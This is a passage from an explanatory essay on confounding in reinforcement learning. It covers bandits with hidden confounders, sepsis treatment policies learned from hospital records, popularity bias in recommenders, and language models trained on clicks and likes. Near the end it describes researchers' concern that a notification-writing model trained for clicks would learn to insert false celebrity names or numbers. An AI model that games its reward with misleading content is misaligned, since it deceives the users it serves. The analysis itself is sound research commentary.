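So far the confounder has added the same amount to every action's reward. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) covers the case where it also changes which action is best. A bandit is a simple reinforcement learning problem, named after slot machines, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the resulting reward.

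In their example, a casino has two machines, M1 and M2. It has found that gamblers' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether the machines are blinking, though the gamblers do not realise this. The casino sets the chance of winning accordingly. The four situations are equally common, and an asterisk marks the machine that gamblers choose when left alone.

| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
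|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 10%* | 50% | 40% | 20%* |
| M2 | 50% | 10%* | 20%* | 40% |

Gamblers who choose their own machine win 15% of the time on either one. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time, so inspectors assign gamblers to machines at random and find that both pay exactly 30%. That figure is correct, but a gambler who always played the machine they were not inclined to choose would win 45% of the time, because their inclination carries information about the hidden situation. Random assignment discards this information, so the trial makes the choice of machine appear not to matter.

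In a second version, the logs and the trial lead to different choices, and neither is the best strategy. Gamblers inclined towards M1 win 40% of the time on it and would win 60% on M2. Those inclined towards M2 win 15% on it and would win 30% on M1. M1 looks better in the logs, by 40% to 15%, but if everyone played it, they would win only 35% of the time. A trial would correctly show that M2 is better on average, at 37.5%. Going against each gambler's inclination would raise the win rate to 45%, the same as for someone who could see the hidden situation.

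Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated three versions of Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, over 1,000 plays. They measured regret against a player who could see the hidden situation. The standard version accumulated regret of about 150 in the first casino and 84 in the second. A version that took the gambler's inclination into account reduced this to 11 and 13. A third version also used the logs, and its regret was about 1 and 5. The logs helped because they correctly show how often people win when they follow their inclination, so the algorithm needed experiments only to learn the results of going against it.

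None of this contradicts the baseline identity. Trial and error can still find the best policy among those that use only what the agent sees, but better policies may exist that use information it does not see. Asking people what they were about to do can recover some of that information, but acting on it means overruling them, which *Compliance-Aware Bandits* argues is often impossible or unethical in medicine. The problem also affects sequences of decisions. As Ashton recounts, Zhang and Bareinboim showed in 2016 that standard methods may not converge to the best policy when there are hidden confounders.

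### Why learning from logs alone is riskier

DQN made its mistake even though it chose its own actions and observed the results. A system that learns only from logs is more vulnerable to this mistake because it never observes the results of its own actions. If a policy wrongly favoured style A, trying both styles on real readers could correct the error, but learning from logs alone provides no such correction. The system's designers usually have to estimate its performance from logs too, so their estimate can repeat the original error.

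In an experiment described in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), Oberst and Sontag trained a treatment policy on data from a simulator of sepsis, a condition in which infection causes life-threatening organ failure. They evaluated the policy with two standard methods that use only logged data, then ran it in the simulator, where it performed poorly. The estimates from the logged data had been too optimistic.

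Logs can still be useful to an agent that goes on to experiment. *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (2020) tested an algorithm that starts from logged data and then tries actions itself. It performed best when the logs had little or no bias. With more bias, an algorithm that ignored the logs and learned only by experiment did better.

Many language models fall between these cases. They learn on-policy from their own responses, but the scores often come from a reward model. If the reward model has learned the false advantage of style A from confounded logs, style A will always score higher, no matter how often the policy tries both styles. Trial and error protects against misplaced credit only when the rewards come from the real outcome, which here is what readers prefer.

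### Learning to treat sepsis from hospital records

Learning by trial and error is difficult in medicine because experimenting freely on patients would be unethical, but records of past treatment are plentiful. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known attempt to learn from such records. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they disagree about how much to give. The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 intensive care admissions at one teaching hospital. It sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. It received a reward of 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

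Komorowski and colleagues then tested the policy on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had been close to the recommended ones. The AI Clinician would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, whereas doctors gave them 17%.

The obvious confounder is how ill the patient is. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, Celi and Faisal from the AI Clinician team, point out that sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often, so treatment can look harmful when it helps. When the group trained its own policies on records from the same hospital database, the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment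 for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, and there were no records of what happened without aggressive treatment. The algorithm therefore favoured options that doctors had rarely or never tried.

An algorithm can adjust for severity only if the patient's recorded state captures it. The *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, which several of the same researchers published in 2019, therefore ask whether the AI has every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions. Even with the right measurements, the algorithm may lose information when it summarises them. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, trained a policy, and repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices.

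Their paper also explains why the evaluation can go wrong. A common method, importance sampling, gives each patient's record a weight:

weight = Πₜ π(new policy's probability of treatment t) / π(doctors' probability of treatment t).

If the new policy always recommends a single treatment in each state, a patient's weight becomes zero as soon as the doctors' treatment differs from the policy's once. In one test, an average of only 25 of 3,855 patients had any weight, and those patients had much shorter stays than usual. Under one version of the method, a policy of never treating anybody scored highest. Only patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors counted towards that score, and they were less ill to begin with.

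Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations is weak evidence for the same reason. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose given. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero for their learned policy, but also for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never gave any treatment. Most of the recommended doses were small, so a large gap usually meant that the patient had received a large dose, and those patients were the sickest.

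In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) applied similar criticisms to the AI Clinician itself. They found it implausible that giving no drugs scored better than the doctors' decisions in most of the 500 models Komorowski and colleagues had built. They argued that the evaluation ignored difficult cases, because a death didn't count against the AI Clinician if it had recommended something different from what the doctors had done. They also built their own version, using 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. In the example they published, their version recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was dangerously low.

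The system's creators replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that it was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready for clinical use. They agreed that the score for giving no drugs came from the healthiest patients and should not be compared with the others. But they argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit from the same bias, because it recommended vasopressors more often than doctors did. They had also excluded treatments that doctors rarely used, and in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model, a fraction of the data and a single hand-picked patient.

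The reply convincingly answers the narrower charge that the AI Clinician had simply learned to withhold treatment, but it does not establish that the estimated value of 84.5 is right. That estimate also depends on patients whose treatment happened to match the recommendations. The comparison is fair only if the 750 states capture everything about a patient's condition that affected both the treatment and the outcome, and no calculation on the same records can confirm that they do.

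Severity could also create the opposite bias and make aggressive treatment look better than it is. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence* that earlier decisions shape the outcomes in hospital records. If doctors recognise that a patient is dying and reduce treatment, an algorithm could conclude that the reduction caused the death. Even the direction of the error is therefore hard to predict.

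*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a different sepsis model on records and then with doctors. The model finds similar past patients and recommends whichever of 12 treatments has the lowest predicted mortality. Evaluated by importance sampling on 6,928 held-out patients, its recommendations scored 2.97 points better than the doctors' decisions, but for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems they scored 2.98 points worse. That 2.98-point difference could easily be due to chance, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant.

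Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 intensive care doctors up to six complex cases each, and had five experts judge every possible treatment in advance. Doctors without advice chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. The model's recommendation was optimal only 31.8% of the time. Doctors who saw the recommendation did better than the model, at 56.3%, partly because they replaced poor recommendations with similar but better treatments. Their advantage over doctors without advice was not statistically significant.

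The experiment shows that a model can look better than doctors in the records and still give poor advice on hard cases, but not that confounding was responsible. The model did about as well for the most severely ill patients as for everyone else, which counts against severity as the explanation. The experiment also measured agreement with experts, not survival. There is still little evidence from patients for this kind of system. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review from September 2026, reports that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, with relatively little use in live care.

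### What trial and error cannot fix

A policy that learns from its own actions can still choose the extraneous cause. The baseline identity applies only to a part of the reward that the action does not affect, and a policy that chooses its own topics affects how much popularity adds to the reward. An on-policy algorithm will therefore correctly learn that the popular topic brings more clicks, and move to it.

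Trial and error doesn't remove popularity feedback either, because the agent's trials change what it is trying to measure. A recommender that planned further ahead would not automatically prefer the item that is ahead now, but it would favour whichever item could eventually collect the most clicks. In the earlier example, that was Y, the better item, because both items' popularity stopped at 8. If X's popularity could reach 10 while Y's still stopped at 8, the recommender would favour X, which would get 15 clicks per showing to Y's 14.

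## What happens when a recommender is rewarded for clicks that popularity drives?

The example with items X and Y assumed that people choose an item partly because others have chosen it. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this assumption on real listeners in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and download it. A random fifth formed an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest each joined one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, so the eight worlds were repeated runs from the same starting point.

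There were two experiments of this kind, with about 700 people in each world. In the first, the songs appeared in a random order for each person. In the second, each world listed its songs from most to least downloaded.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

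This is direct evidence of popularity feedback. Similar listeners with the same songs produced different hits, so a song's downloads in any one world don't reliably indicate its quality. The second experiment is closer to a recommender that ranks by clicks, because popular songs got a better position and a visible download count. However, comparing the two experiments is less reliable than comparing results within each, because Salganik and colleagues recruited the two groups from different parts of the website. Women made up 36% of the first group and 74% of the second.

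The download counts may have worked mainly by changing which songs people tried. In the first experiment, people who saw the counts downloaded 30% of the songs they listened to, compared with 29% for people who did not. In the second, the figures were 40% and 39%. Listeners were also much more likely to download songs with high average ratings (a correlation of 0.87). These totals could hide changes for individual songs, but they suggest that people who had heard a song mostly downloaded it because they liked it. A click usually comes earlier, when someone is deciding what to try, and popularity seems to matter more at that point.

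Even false popularity can drive clicks. *Leading the Herd astray* describes an experiment with 12,207 participants in which the researchers inverted the true popularity of songs on a music website. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although this was not true of the market as a whole. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how popularity might instead correct itself. If enough people ignore the crowd and choose the better option, later people have a reason to choose it too, and it may eventually take the lead. A greedy recommender can prevent this correction because it may never show the better item, whereas the music website always offered all 48 songs.

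### Popularity as a confounder in click logs

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, put popularity into a causal diagram:

item shown ← popularity → click

The click also depends on the user and the item. The arrow from popularity to the click represents people's tendency to follow the crowd. The arrow from popularity to the item shown represents the tendency of recommenders that learn from past clicks to show popular items more often. Popularity is a confounder in the strict sense because it affects both the item shown and the click.

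Showing items at random would remove the arrow into the item shown, but only the platform can do this, and random recommendations annoy users. Zhang and colleagues instead adjust for popularity in the logs. They divide the log into periods of equal length and define an item's popularity, m, as its share of all the clicks in a period. They then train a model in which

click score = match(user, item) × m^γ.

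The match is a positive number from an ordinary recommendation model, and γ controls how strongly popularity affects clicks. Training pushes the scores of items a user clicked above those of items the user did not click. If γ is 0.25, the highest value tested, an item 16 times as popular as another gets twice the score for the same match, because 16^0.25 = 2. The model can therefore account for a popular item's extra clicks without treating them as a sign of a better match.

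The next step is to apply the adjustment formula, which averages over popularity. Because popularity is a separate multiplier, this averaging multiplies every item's match by the same constant. The system can therefore rank items by match alone and get the same order without calculating the average.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues add a chosen amount of popularity back when the system makes recommendations. They multiply the match by a forecast of the item's popularity, again raised to a power. The forecast continues the latest trend:

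forecast = latest m + α × (latest m − previous m).

Suppose item X has a match score of 2, item Y has a match score of 3, and X is 16 times as popular as Y. Y ranks first on match alone. Multiplying each match score by the item's popularity to the power of 0.25 brings popularity back into the ranking. This doubles X's score relative to Y's, so X ranks first by 4 to 3.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 7.7 million clicks from the video app Kwai, 7.2 million film ratings from the review site Douban, and 1.8 million likes from a Tencent video platform. The models had to predict which items users would click, rate or like in the last of ten periods. The table gives the percentage of those items that appeared in each user's top 20 recommendations.

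| | Kwai | Douban | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently popular items, the same for everyone | 0.74 | 3.98 | 3.60 |
| Ordinary model | 0.54 | 2.74 | 5.53 |
| Ordinary model plus forecast popularity | 2.01 | 4.86 | 10.72 |
| Adjusted model | 1.43 | 4.53 | 7.15 |
| Adjusted model plus forecast popularity | 2.88 | 5.65 | 13.98 |

The adjusted model beat the ordinary one on all three datasets. This suggests that the ordinary model had treated clicks that came from popularity as a sign of users' interests. A second check supports this. Zhang and colleagues sorted the items into ten groups with equal total popularity, from a few very popular items to many obscure ones. The ordinary model recommended the most popular group most often, and each less popular group less often. The adjusted model's recommendations were closer to the even split in the log.

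The adjustment has two weaknesses. An item's popularity in a period includes the clicks that the model is meant to explain, so it is partly a result of what the platform showed. The diagram also has no arrow from quality to popularity, although Zhang and colleagues say that some items are popular because they are good. If they are right, the model may attribute some of the effect of quality to popularity.

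### Is some popularity worth keeping?

Zhang and colleagues argue against removing all of popularity's influence, because doing so would hold back items that are good or in fashion. Their results seem to support this. Adding forecast popularity improved both the ordinary and the adjusted model on every dataset, and it improved the ordinary model more than the adjustment did. On Kwai and Douban, showing everyone the same recently popular items worked better than the ordinary personalised model.

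But these results show only that popularity helps to predict clicks. The same influences, including the platform's choice of what to show, affected clicks in both the training data and the final period. A model could therefore score well by predicting what the platform would promote.

Zhu, Ma and Li (2023), in *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems*, give an example of how a log can be misleading when people don't see items at random. Two horror fans would give every horror film five stars and hate romances, and two romance fans would do the opposite. If they all rate only films they like, every rating in the log is five stars. A model that predicts five stars for every film fits the log perfectly but is useless as a recommender.

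The type of test also affects which methods score well. DICE, a rival method, is designed to separate users' interests from their tendency to follow the crowd. Its creators evaluated it on test data they had balanced across items, which removes the advantage of guessing popular ones. In Zhang and colleagues' unbalanced test, DICE did slightly worse than the ordinary model on all three datasets. They take this as evidence against removing popularity's influence altogether, but it could equally mean that their test favors recommending popular items.

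The Douban data could have provided a better test because it includes users' ratings of the films, but Zhang and colleagues counted every rating as a success, however low. If someone watched a film because it was popular and gave it one star, recommending that film still improved the model's score. Counting only high ratings would have come closer to measuring whether users benefited.

People can enjoy an item more because others know it, as Tennenholtz and colleagues note, so some popularity may still be worth keeping. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity*, argue that the right amount differs between users. In the Douban data, 14,975 users made less than half their clicks on the most popular tenth of films, while 32,823 clicked on them more often. Over time, 33,168 users switched between clicking on popular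 films frequently and infrequently, while 15,556 did not.

Tan and colleagues therefore forecast each user's taste for popular items as well as each item's popularity. Their method found up to 20.4% more of the right items than earlier methods, even before they added the forecasts. They also try to separate quality from popularity, but their training makes the quality estimate proportional to an item's all-time clicks, so it is not independent of popularity. The evidence about users' tastes is also uncertain, because someone who clicks mostly on popular films may prefer them, or the site may have shown them few others.

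### Why caution favours popular items

The methods above predict one choice at a time. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a whole session. The Matthew effect is the tendency of the rich to get richer.

These recommenders learn from logs, which creates a risk beyond confounding. A model's predictions are least reliable for items with few records, and a policy that looks for the highest predicted reward will tend to pick items that the model overrates. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty:

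training reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty.

Suppose a niche video has a predicted reward of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.3, while a popular video has a predicted reward of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05. If λ is 0.5, the training rewards are 0.55 and 0.575, so the policy chooses the popular video even though the model predicts the user will like it less. When Gao and colleagues increased λ, the average reward per recommendation rose, but so did the share of recommendations from the most popular categories.

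This is a form of choosing the extraneous cause, although here popularity affects the reward through the penalty instead of through clicks. The policy correctly maximises a training reward that favours items with many records. This preference could also perpetuate itself, because more records of niche videos would reduce their penalty, but a recommender that avoids those videos will not collect any.

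To counter this, Gao and colleagues add a bonus for variety:

training reward = predicted reward − λ₁ × uncertainty + λ₂ × variety.

They calculate variety by finding points in the logs where users had just seen the same few videos, then measuring the entropy of the next video. Entropy is lowest when the same video always followed and highest when many videos followed equally often. The bonus depends on what the user has already seen and not on the next choice, so it cannot affect that choice directly, for the same reason that a baseline cancels out. Instead, it favours recommendations that lead to viewing histories after which the logs show a wide range of next videos.

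Gao and colleagues tested the policies on simulated users built from two datasets. In KuaiRec, 1,411 people had watched all 3,327 videos, so the simulator could look up the response to any recommendation. The reward was the proportion of the video that the simulated user watched. KuaiRand contains about 1.2 million recommendations that the platform inserted into people's feeds at random, so popularity didn't affect which of these videos people saw. Gao and colleagues used these recommendations to estimate the missing responses, and the reward was a click.

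In the main test, a simulated user left after 30 recommendations, or earlier if the policy repeated a category too soon, judged over a window of four recommendations. The last column of the table gives the share of recommendations from dominant categories, which are the most popular categories that together cover 80% of the items in the training data.

| | Reward per video | Videos per session | Total reward | Dominant categories |
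|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec, no penalty | 0.77 | 15.6 | 12.0 | 36% |
| KuaiRec, uncertainty penalty | 0.89 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 48% |
| KuaiRec, penalty and variety bonus | 0.77 | 26.7 | 20.5 | 38% |
| KuaiRand, no penalty | 0.43 | 25.3 | 10.9 | 31% |
| KuaiRand, uncertainty penalty | 0.44 | 25.0 | 10.9 | 34% |
| KuaiRand, penalty and variety bonus | 0.43 | 27.6 | 11.9 | 30% |

On KuaiRec, the uncertainty penalty improved individual recommendations but shortened sessions. Adding the variety bonus raised the total reward by 79%. On KuaiRand, the penalty made little difference and the bonus raised the total by only 8%. A more conservative method, which learns only from high-confidence records, did far worse. On KuaiRand, 99.8% of its recommendations came from dominant categories, and the simulated users left after about two videos.

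The bonus more likely produced the large gain on KuaiRec by leading the policy to alternate between categories than by leading it to recommend less popular ones. The policy with no penalty used dominant categories about as often as the policy with the bonus, yet its sessions were much shorter. Another method, which reweights the logs to correct for uneven exposure, used dominant categories only 22% of the time, and its sessions lasted 16.7 videos. Alternating between categories kept the simulated users from leaving, and when Gao and colleagues made the users more tolerant of repetition, other methods could do better.

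Gao and colleagues justify the rule for leaving with real logs from 27,285 users of a video app and 120,322 listeners on the music service Last.fm. People whose viewing or listening was more repetitive were less likely to return the next day. Very active users repeat more but are also more likely to return, so the researchers compared only people with similar activity levels. The pattern held in nearly every group.

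Next-day return is a better sign of satisfaction than a click, but this is still an association. Repetition is also not the same as popularity, because a fan can play one obscure band all day. The simulations leave out popularity feedback, since showing a video to one simulated user never makes it more attractive to another.

### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders use a language model to generate recommendations as text. Each item has a code of several tokens, the units of text that the model produces, and the model generates the code of the item it predicts the user will choose next. Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, tested three such systems on Amazon review data and found that the most popular fifth of items filled over 97% of the places in the recommendation lists. One system, LC-Rec, gave 24,212 places to these items and 560 to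 all the others. Enlarging its language model from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters reduced the average popularity of its recommendations by about a third but did not remove the imbalance.

Yin and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the training method. Each training step raises the probability of the correct token and lowers the probabilities of the others. Tokens that mainly belong to rare items are seldom correct, so training mostly lowers their probabilities. A rare item also competes with popular ones at several points in its code. If its probability is too low by a factor of 1.5 at each of four points, its overall probability is too low by a factor of about five. As with misplaced credit, the model's predictions of users' choices are wrong, but the cause is the training method, not a confounder.

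Their own system, Ghost, gives each rare item the code of the most similar popular item plus some extra tokens, so that the two compete at only one point. It also penalises the model for favouring popular items that resemble the correct rare one. With these changes, less popular items received 38% of the places in the recommendation lists, but the lists contained the user's actual next item 7.5% less often than LC-Rec's, on average. The recommendations may have been worse, or Ghost may only have been worse at predicting purchases that popularity had caused.

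This analysis covers models that learn to imitate past choices, not reinforcement learning. A recommender that began reinforcement learning from such a model would rarely recommend less popular items, so it would get little evidence about whether users liked them.

Netflix has tried to reward something better than immediate engagement. In *GenRec*, Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026) describe a language-model recommender that the company trained on its members' viewing. They report that language models without this training recommend globally popular titles too often. They also worry that simply imitating past viewing could favour binge-watching and immediate clicks over exploration and long-term retention.

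They therefore use reward models to estimate how strongly each kind of engagement correlates with long-term outcomes, such as members returning to the service or exploring more of the catalogue. These estimates, together with rewards for balancing different types of content, determine how much weight each past choice gets in training. This is weighted imitation, not full reinforcement learning. In preliminary experiments, reinforcement learning brought further gains over plain imitation, but it cost too much to train.

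Li and colleagues compared GenRec with Netflix's existing system in a four-week randomised trial on about 10% of Netflix's traffic. GenRec improved both short-term and long-term metrics, and its gain on the main metric was tiny (0.006%) but statistically significant. Its final stage of training used far fewer labelled examples than the existing system used. Unlike the simulations and the tests on old logs, this trial measured how real people responded to the recommendations. But the two systems differ in many ways, so the trial cannot show whether the long-term rewards caused the improvement. Li and colleagues do not report whether GenRec recommended fewer popular titles.

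Long-term rewards can also misplace credit. Suppose enthusiastic members watch new hits first and would have stayed with Netflix anyway. A reward model that learns from past correlations would then overrate the hits.

Return visits also show only what people do, not whether they think their time was well spent. Of the experiments described here, only the music study compared people's choices with their own ratings of what they had chosen, and it did not train a recommender.

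## What does a language model learn when it is rewarded with clicks and likes?

A recommender chooses among existing items, so an item's popularity can always affect its clicks. Designers have more control when a language model writes the text that goes with an item. If they give the same advertisement or video two different texts, its popularity affects the clicks on both, so the difference between the two click rates shows the effect of the writing better than either rate alone. Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have trained reward models on such pairs. Systems that learn from likes have usually had no such pairs, so factors other than the writing can affect their rewards more.

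### Comparing two texts for the same item

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that Meta trained to rewrite advertisements. An advertiser types some text, the model suggests alternatives, and the advertiser chooses up to five versions to run. Meta's earlier model learned by imitating curated rewrites. To make AdLlama, Meta took an improved version of that model and trained it further using data on each advertisement's click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times people saw the advertisement.

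Click rates for different advertisements are hard to compare because they also depend on the image, the audience and the type of business. Jiang and colleagues therefore used records from Multiple Text Options, an older feature that lets advertisers write several texts for one advertisement. The versions share an image, title and targeting criteria. The researchers kept English texts with at least 2,000 views and formed about 7 million pairs, marking the text with the higher click rate in each pair as preferred.

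The reward model gives each text a score, r. It predicts that text 1 will beat text 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. If a striking image made every text for an advertisement more successful, it would add the same amount to r₁ and r₂, and the prediction would not change. Training on pairs therefore doesn't teach the model to attribute the image's effect to the text. Jiang and colleagues also tried a reward model that predicted each text's click rate directly, and found it worse at ranking similar texts.

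The paired reward model chose the text with the higher click rate in about 57% of new pairs, where guessing would get 50%. This is a weak result, but the labels are noisy. Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and each gets 2,000 views. The text with the lower true rate would have the higher recorded rate about 36% of the time by chance, so even a judge that always chose the text with the higher true rate would agree with only 64% of such labels.

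AdLlama then trained to maximise

score − β × KL divergence − α × length,

where β and α set the strength of the two penalties. Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the model tended to write texts that were too long. Even with both penalties, the score kept rising after the texts had started to become repetitive or irrelevant, which is over-optimisation. To choose which version of the model to keep, they used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human comparisons.

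Kuaishou compares push notifications in pairs to choose which to send. These are short messages that invite people to open its app and watch a video. In *PushGen*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) sent different notifications for the same video to a small share of users and trained a reward model to predict which notification in each pair would get the higher click rate. They rejected scoring notifications one at a time because clicks also depend on the video's topic, its quality and how popular its author is. The reward model was right in 74% of pairs. This does not show that it is better than Meta's, because the two companies' pairs may differ in how far apart the click rates are and how noisy the labels are.

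### Did both texts reach the same kinds of people?

Two versions of an ad with the same target audience can still reach different people within it. AdLlama's pairs came from a Facebook feature that, according to MarTech's launch report, *Responsive ads come to Facebook with Multiple Text Optimization*, shows whichever combination of texts it predicts will do best. Jon Loomer's *How Many Primary Text Variations Should You Provide?* quotes Meta's advice that more versions help to "personalize your ad for each person who sees it".

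Personalisation can make the better text look worse, even if the delivery system works perfectly. Suppose half the audience are enthusiasts for the product, and the click rates are:

| | Enthusiasts | Others | Average if everyone sees this text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 8% | 3% | 5.5% |
| Text B | 9% | 1% | 5% |

The system would show B to the enthusiasts and A to everyone else. B would then have a click rate of 9% and A 3%, so the pair would count as a clear win for B, although A does better when everyone sees the same text. Enthusiasm is a confounder here, and the reward model wrongly attributes its effect to the text.

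The text can also influence who sees the advertisement. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) gives the example of a landscaper who compares an advertisement about beautiful gardens with one about sustainable gardens. The platform may show the second to people who comment on nature posts, and those people might respond well to anything from this landscaper. The paper shows that such differences in audience can change the size of the measured difference between two advertisements and even reverse its direction. The text does bring in the extra clicks, but by bringing the advertisement a different audience. A policy that learned to write for people who click readily would be relying on the extraneous cause.

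*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measures how common these differences are in 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests, which compare alternative advertising campaigns. For each characteristic of the people who saw the campaigns, the paper divides the difference between the groups' averages by the standard deviation. The result was above 0.2, a common threshold for a meaningful difference, in 22% of comparisons. Some imbalance was inevitable, because many advertisers had deliberately varied the audience or the budget. But it persisted in the 46,912 tests where the campaigns had the same goal, audience, budget and bids. In those tests, 14.4% of comparisons exceeded the threshold for campaigns aimed at actions such as purchases, and 5.1% did for campaigns aimed only at product awareness.

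The imbalance can be reduced. Burtch and colleagues found no clear evidence of it in 20 tests that had identical settings, aimed only at awareness, and showed each person the advertisement about once. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a field experiment on comments below social media advertisements, took similar precautions. It gave each version the same budget, launched all the versions together, tried to show each person only one advertisement, and spent enough to reach nearly everyone in the chosen area.

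AdLlama's pairs came from ordinary campaigns, where advertisers had little reason to take such precautions. Jiang and colleagues attribute differences in click rates directly to the text, but they do not report who saw each version. Burtch and colleagues did not study Multiple Text Options, so the size of the error in AdLlama's training data is unknown. The error could be larger than in an A/B test, because an A/B test at least divides users at random before the delivery system chooses among them.

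### What the AdLlama trial measured

Bias in the training data would not invalidate the trial of the finished model, because Meta assigned advertisers to models at random. For ten weeks in early 2024, 34,849 advertisers in the United States had access to either AdLlama or the imitation model. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7% (p = 0.0296), from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but could be small. A simpler comparison, total clicks divided by total views, gave 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama.

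The gain may have causes other than better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their texts, though no more advertisements. Extra versions give the delivery system more to choose from, which could raise the click rate even if the average text was no better. AdLlama's texts may also have reached people who were more likely to click. The explanation may not matter to an advertiser who wants clicks, but it matters for judging whether the model learned to write well.

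Clicks are a proxy. Jiang and colleagues say in a footnote that the true goal is usually conversions, such as purchases, and that they used clicks because conversions are too rare to give a reliable signal. They nevertheless describe the higher click rate as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, although the trial's results do not include purchases. The number of views did not change significantly, so a 6.7% rise in clicks would bring no extra purchases if purchases per click fell by about 6%. This could happen if the new texts attracted curious people who had no intention of buying.

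### Celebrity names and striking numbers

Pairing controls for the item but not for differences in the text itself. Bie and colleagues found that mentioning a pop idol or a specific number often makes people much more likely to click on a notification. They explored several reinforcement learning methods for training the model that writes the notifications, but decided not to use them yet because they were concerned that the model would learn to include names and numbers whether or not the video supported them. They don't report how often this happened in their experiments.

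Suppose an accurate notification gets a click rate of 4%, and one that falsely promises a famous singer gets 6%. A reward model that prefers the second correctly predicts which gets more clicks, and training it on more pairs would only strengthen that preference. The model is then rewarding an extraneous cause of clicks, the false promise. To prevent this, someone has to check the notification against the video. Bie and colleagues plan to add content checks before they return to reinforcement learning.

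For now, they train the writing model to imitate past notifications in several styles, such as suspenseful or practical. The writing model produces several candidates for each video, and the reward model picks one. The reward model still favours celebrity names, but it can only pick them when the writing model includes them. Reinforcement learning would teach the writing model to include them more often.

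Clicks also influence the imitation stage. Bie and colleagues give each training example a weight that includes

0.35 × min(click rate, 10%) / 10%.

A notification with a click rate of 10% therefore gets 0.35 from this term, compared with 0.035 for one with a rate of 1%. These rates come from different videos, so an author's popularity can affect the training after all. However, the researchers also excluded notifications if too many viewers left the video quickly or gave negative feedback. These measures reflect what people thought after clicking, so a notification that makes a false promise is less likely to do well on them.

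In live tests, the new notifications got 14.1% more clicks than the ones they replaced, and the number of people using the app each day rose by 0.067%. The old notifications came from a far larger language model, so model size doesn't explain the improvement. The published results don't show whether the new notifications were more accurate or people watched more of the videos they opened.

### Hearts at the end of a conversation

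Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can add a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They used a million examples and ensured that 10% had hearts, because only about 0.1% of replies get one in normal use.

Each label in these data belongs to one reply in one conversation, with no paired reply for comparison, so a heart might reflect the user's mood or an earlier reply. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters on a public dataset of paired replies. When they trained a reward model on one randomly chosen reply from each pair, its accuracy at ranking pairs fell by only 3%.

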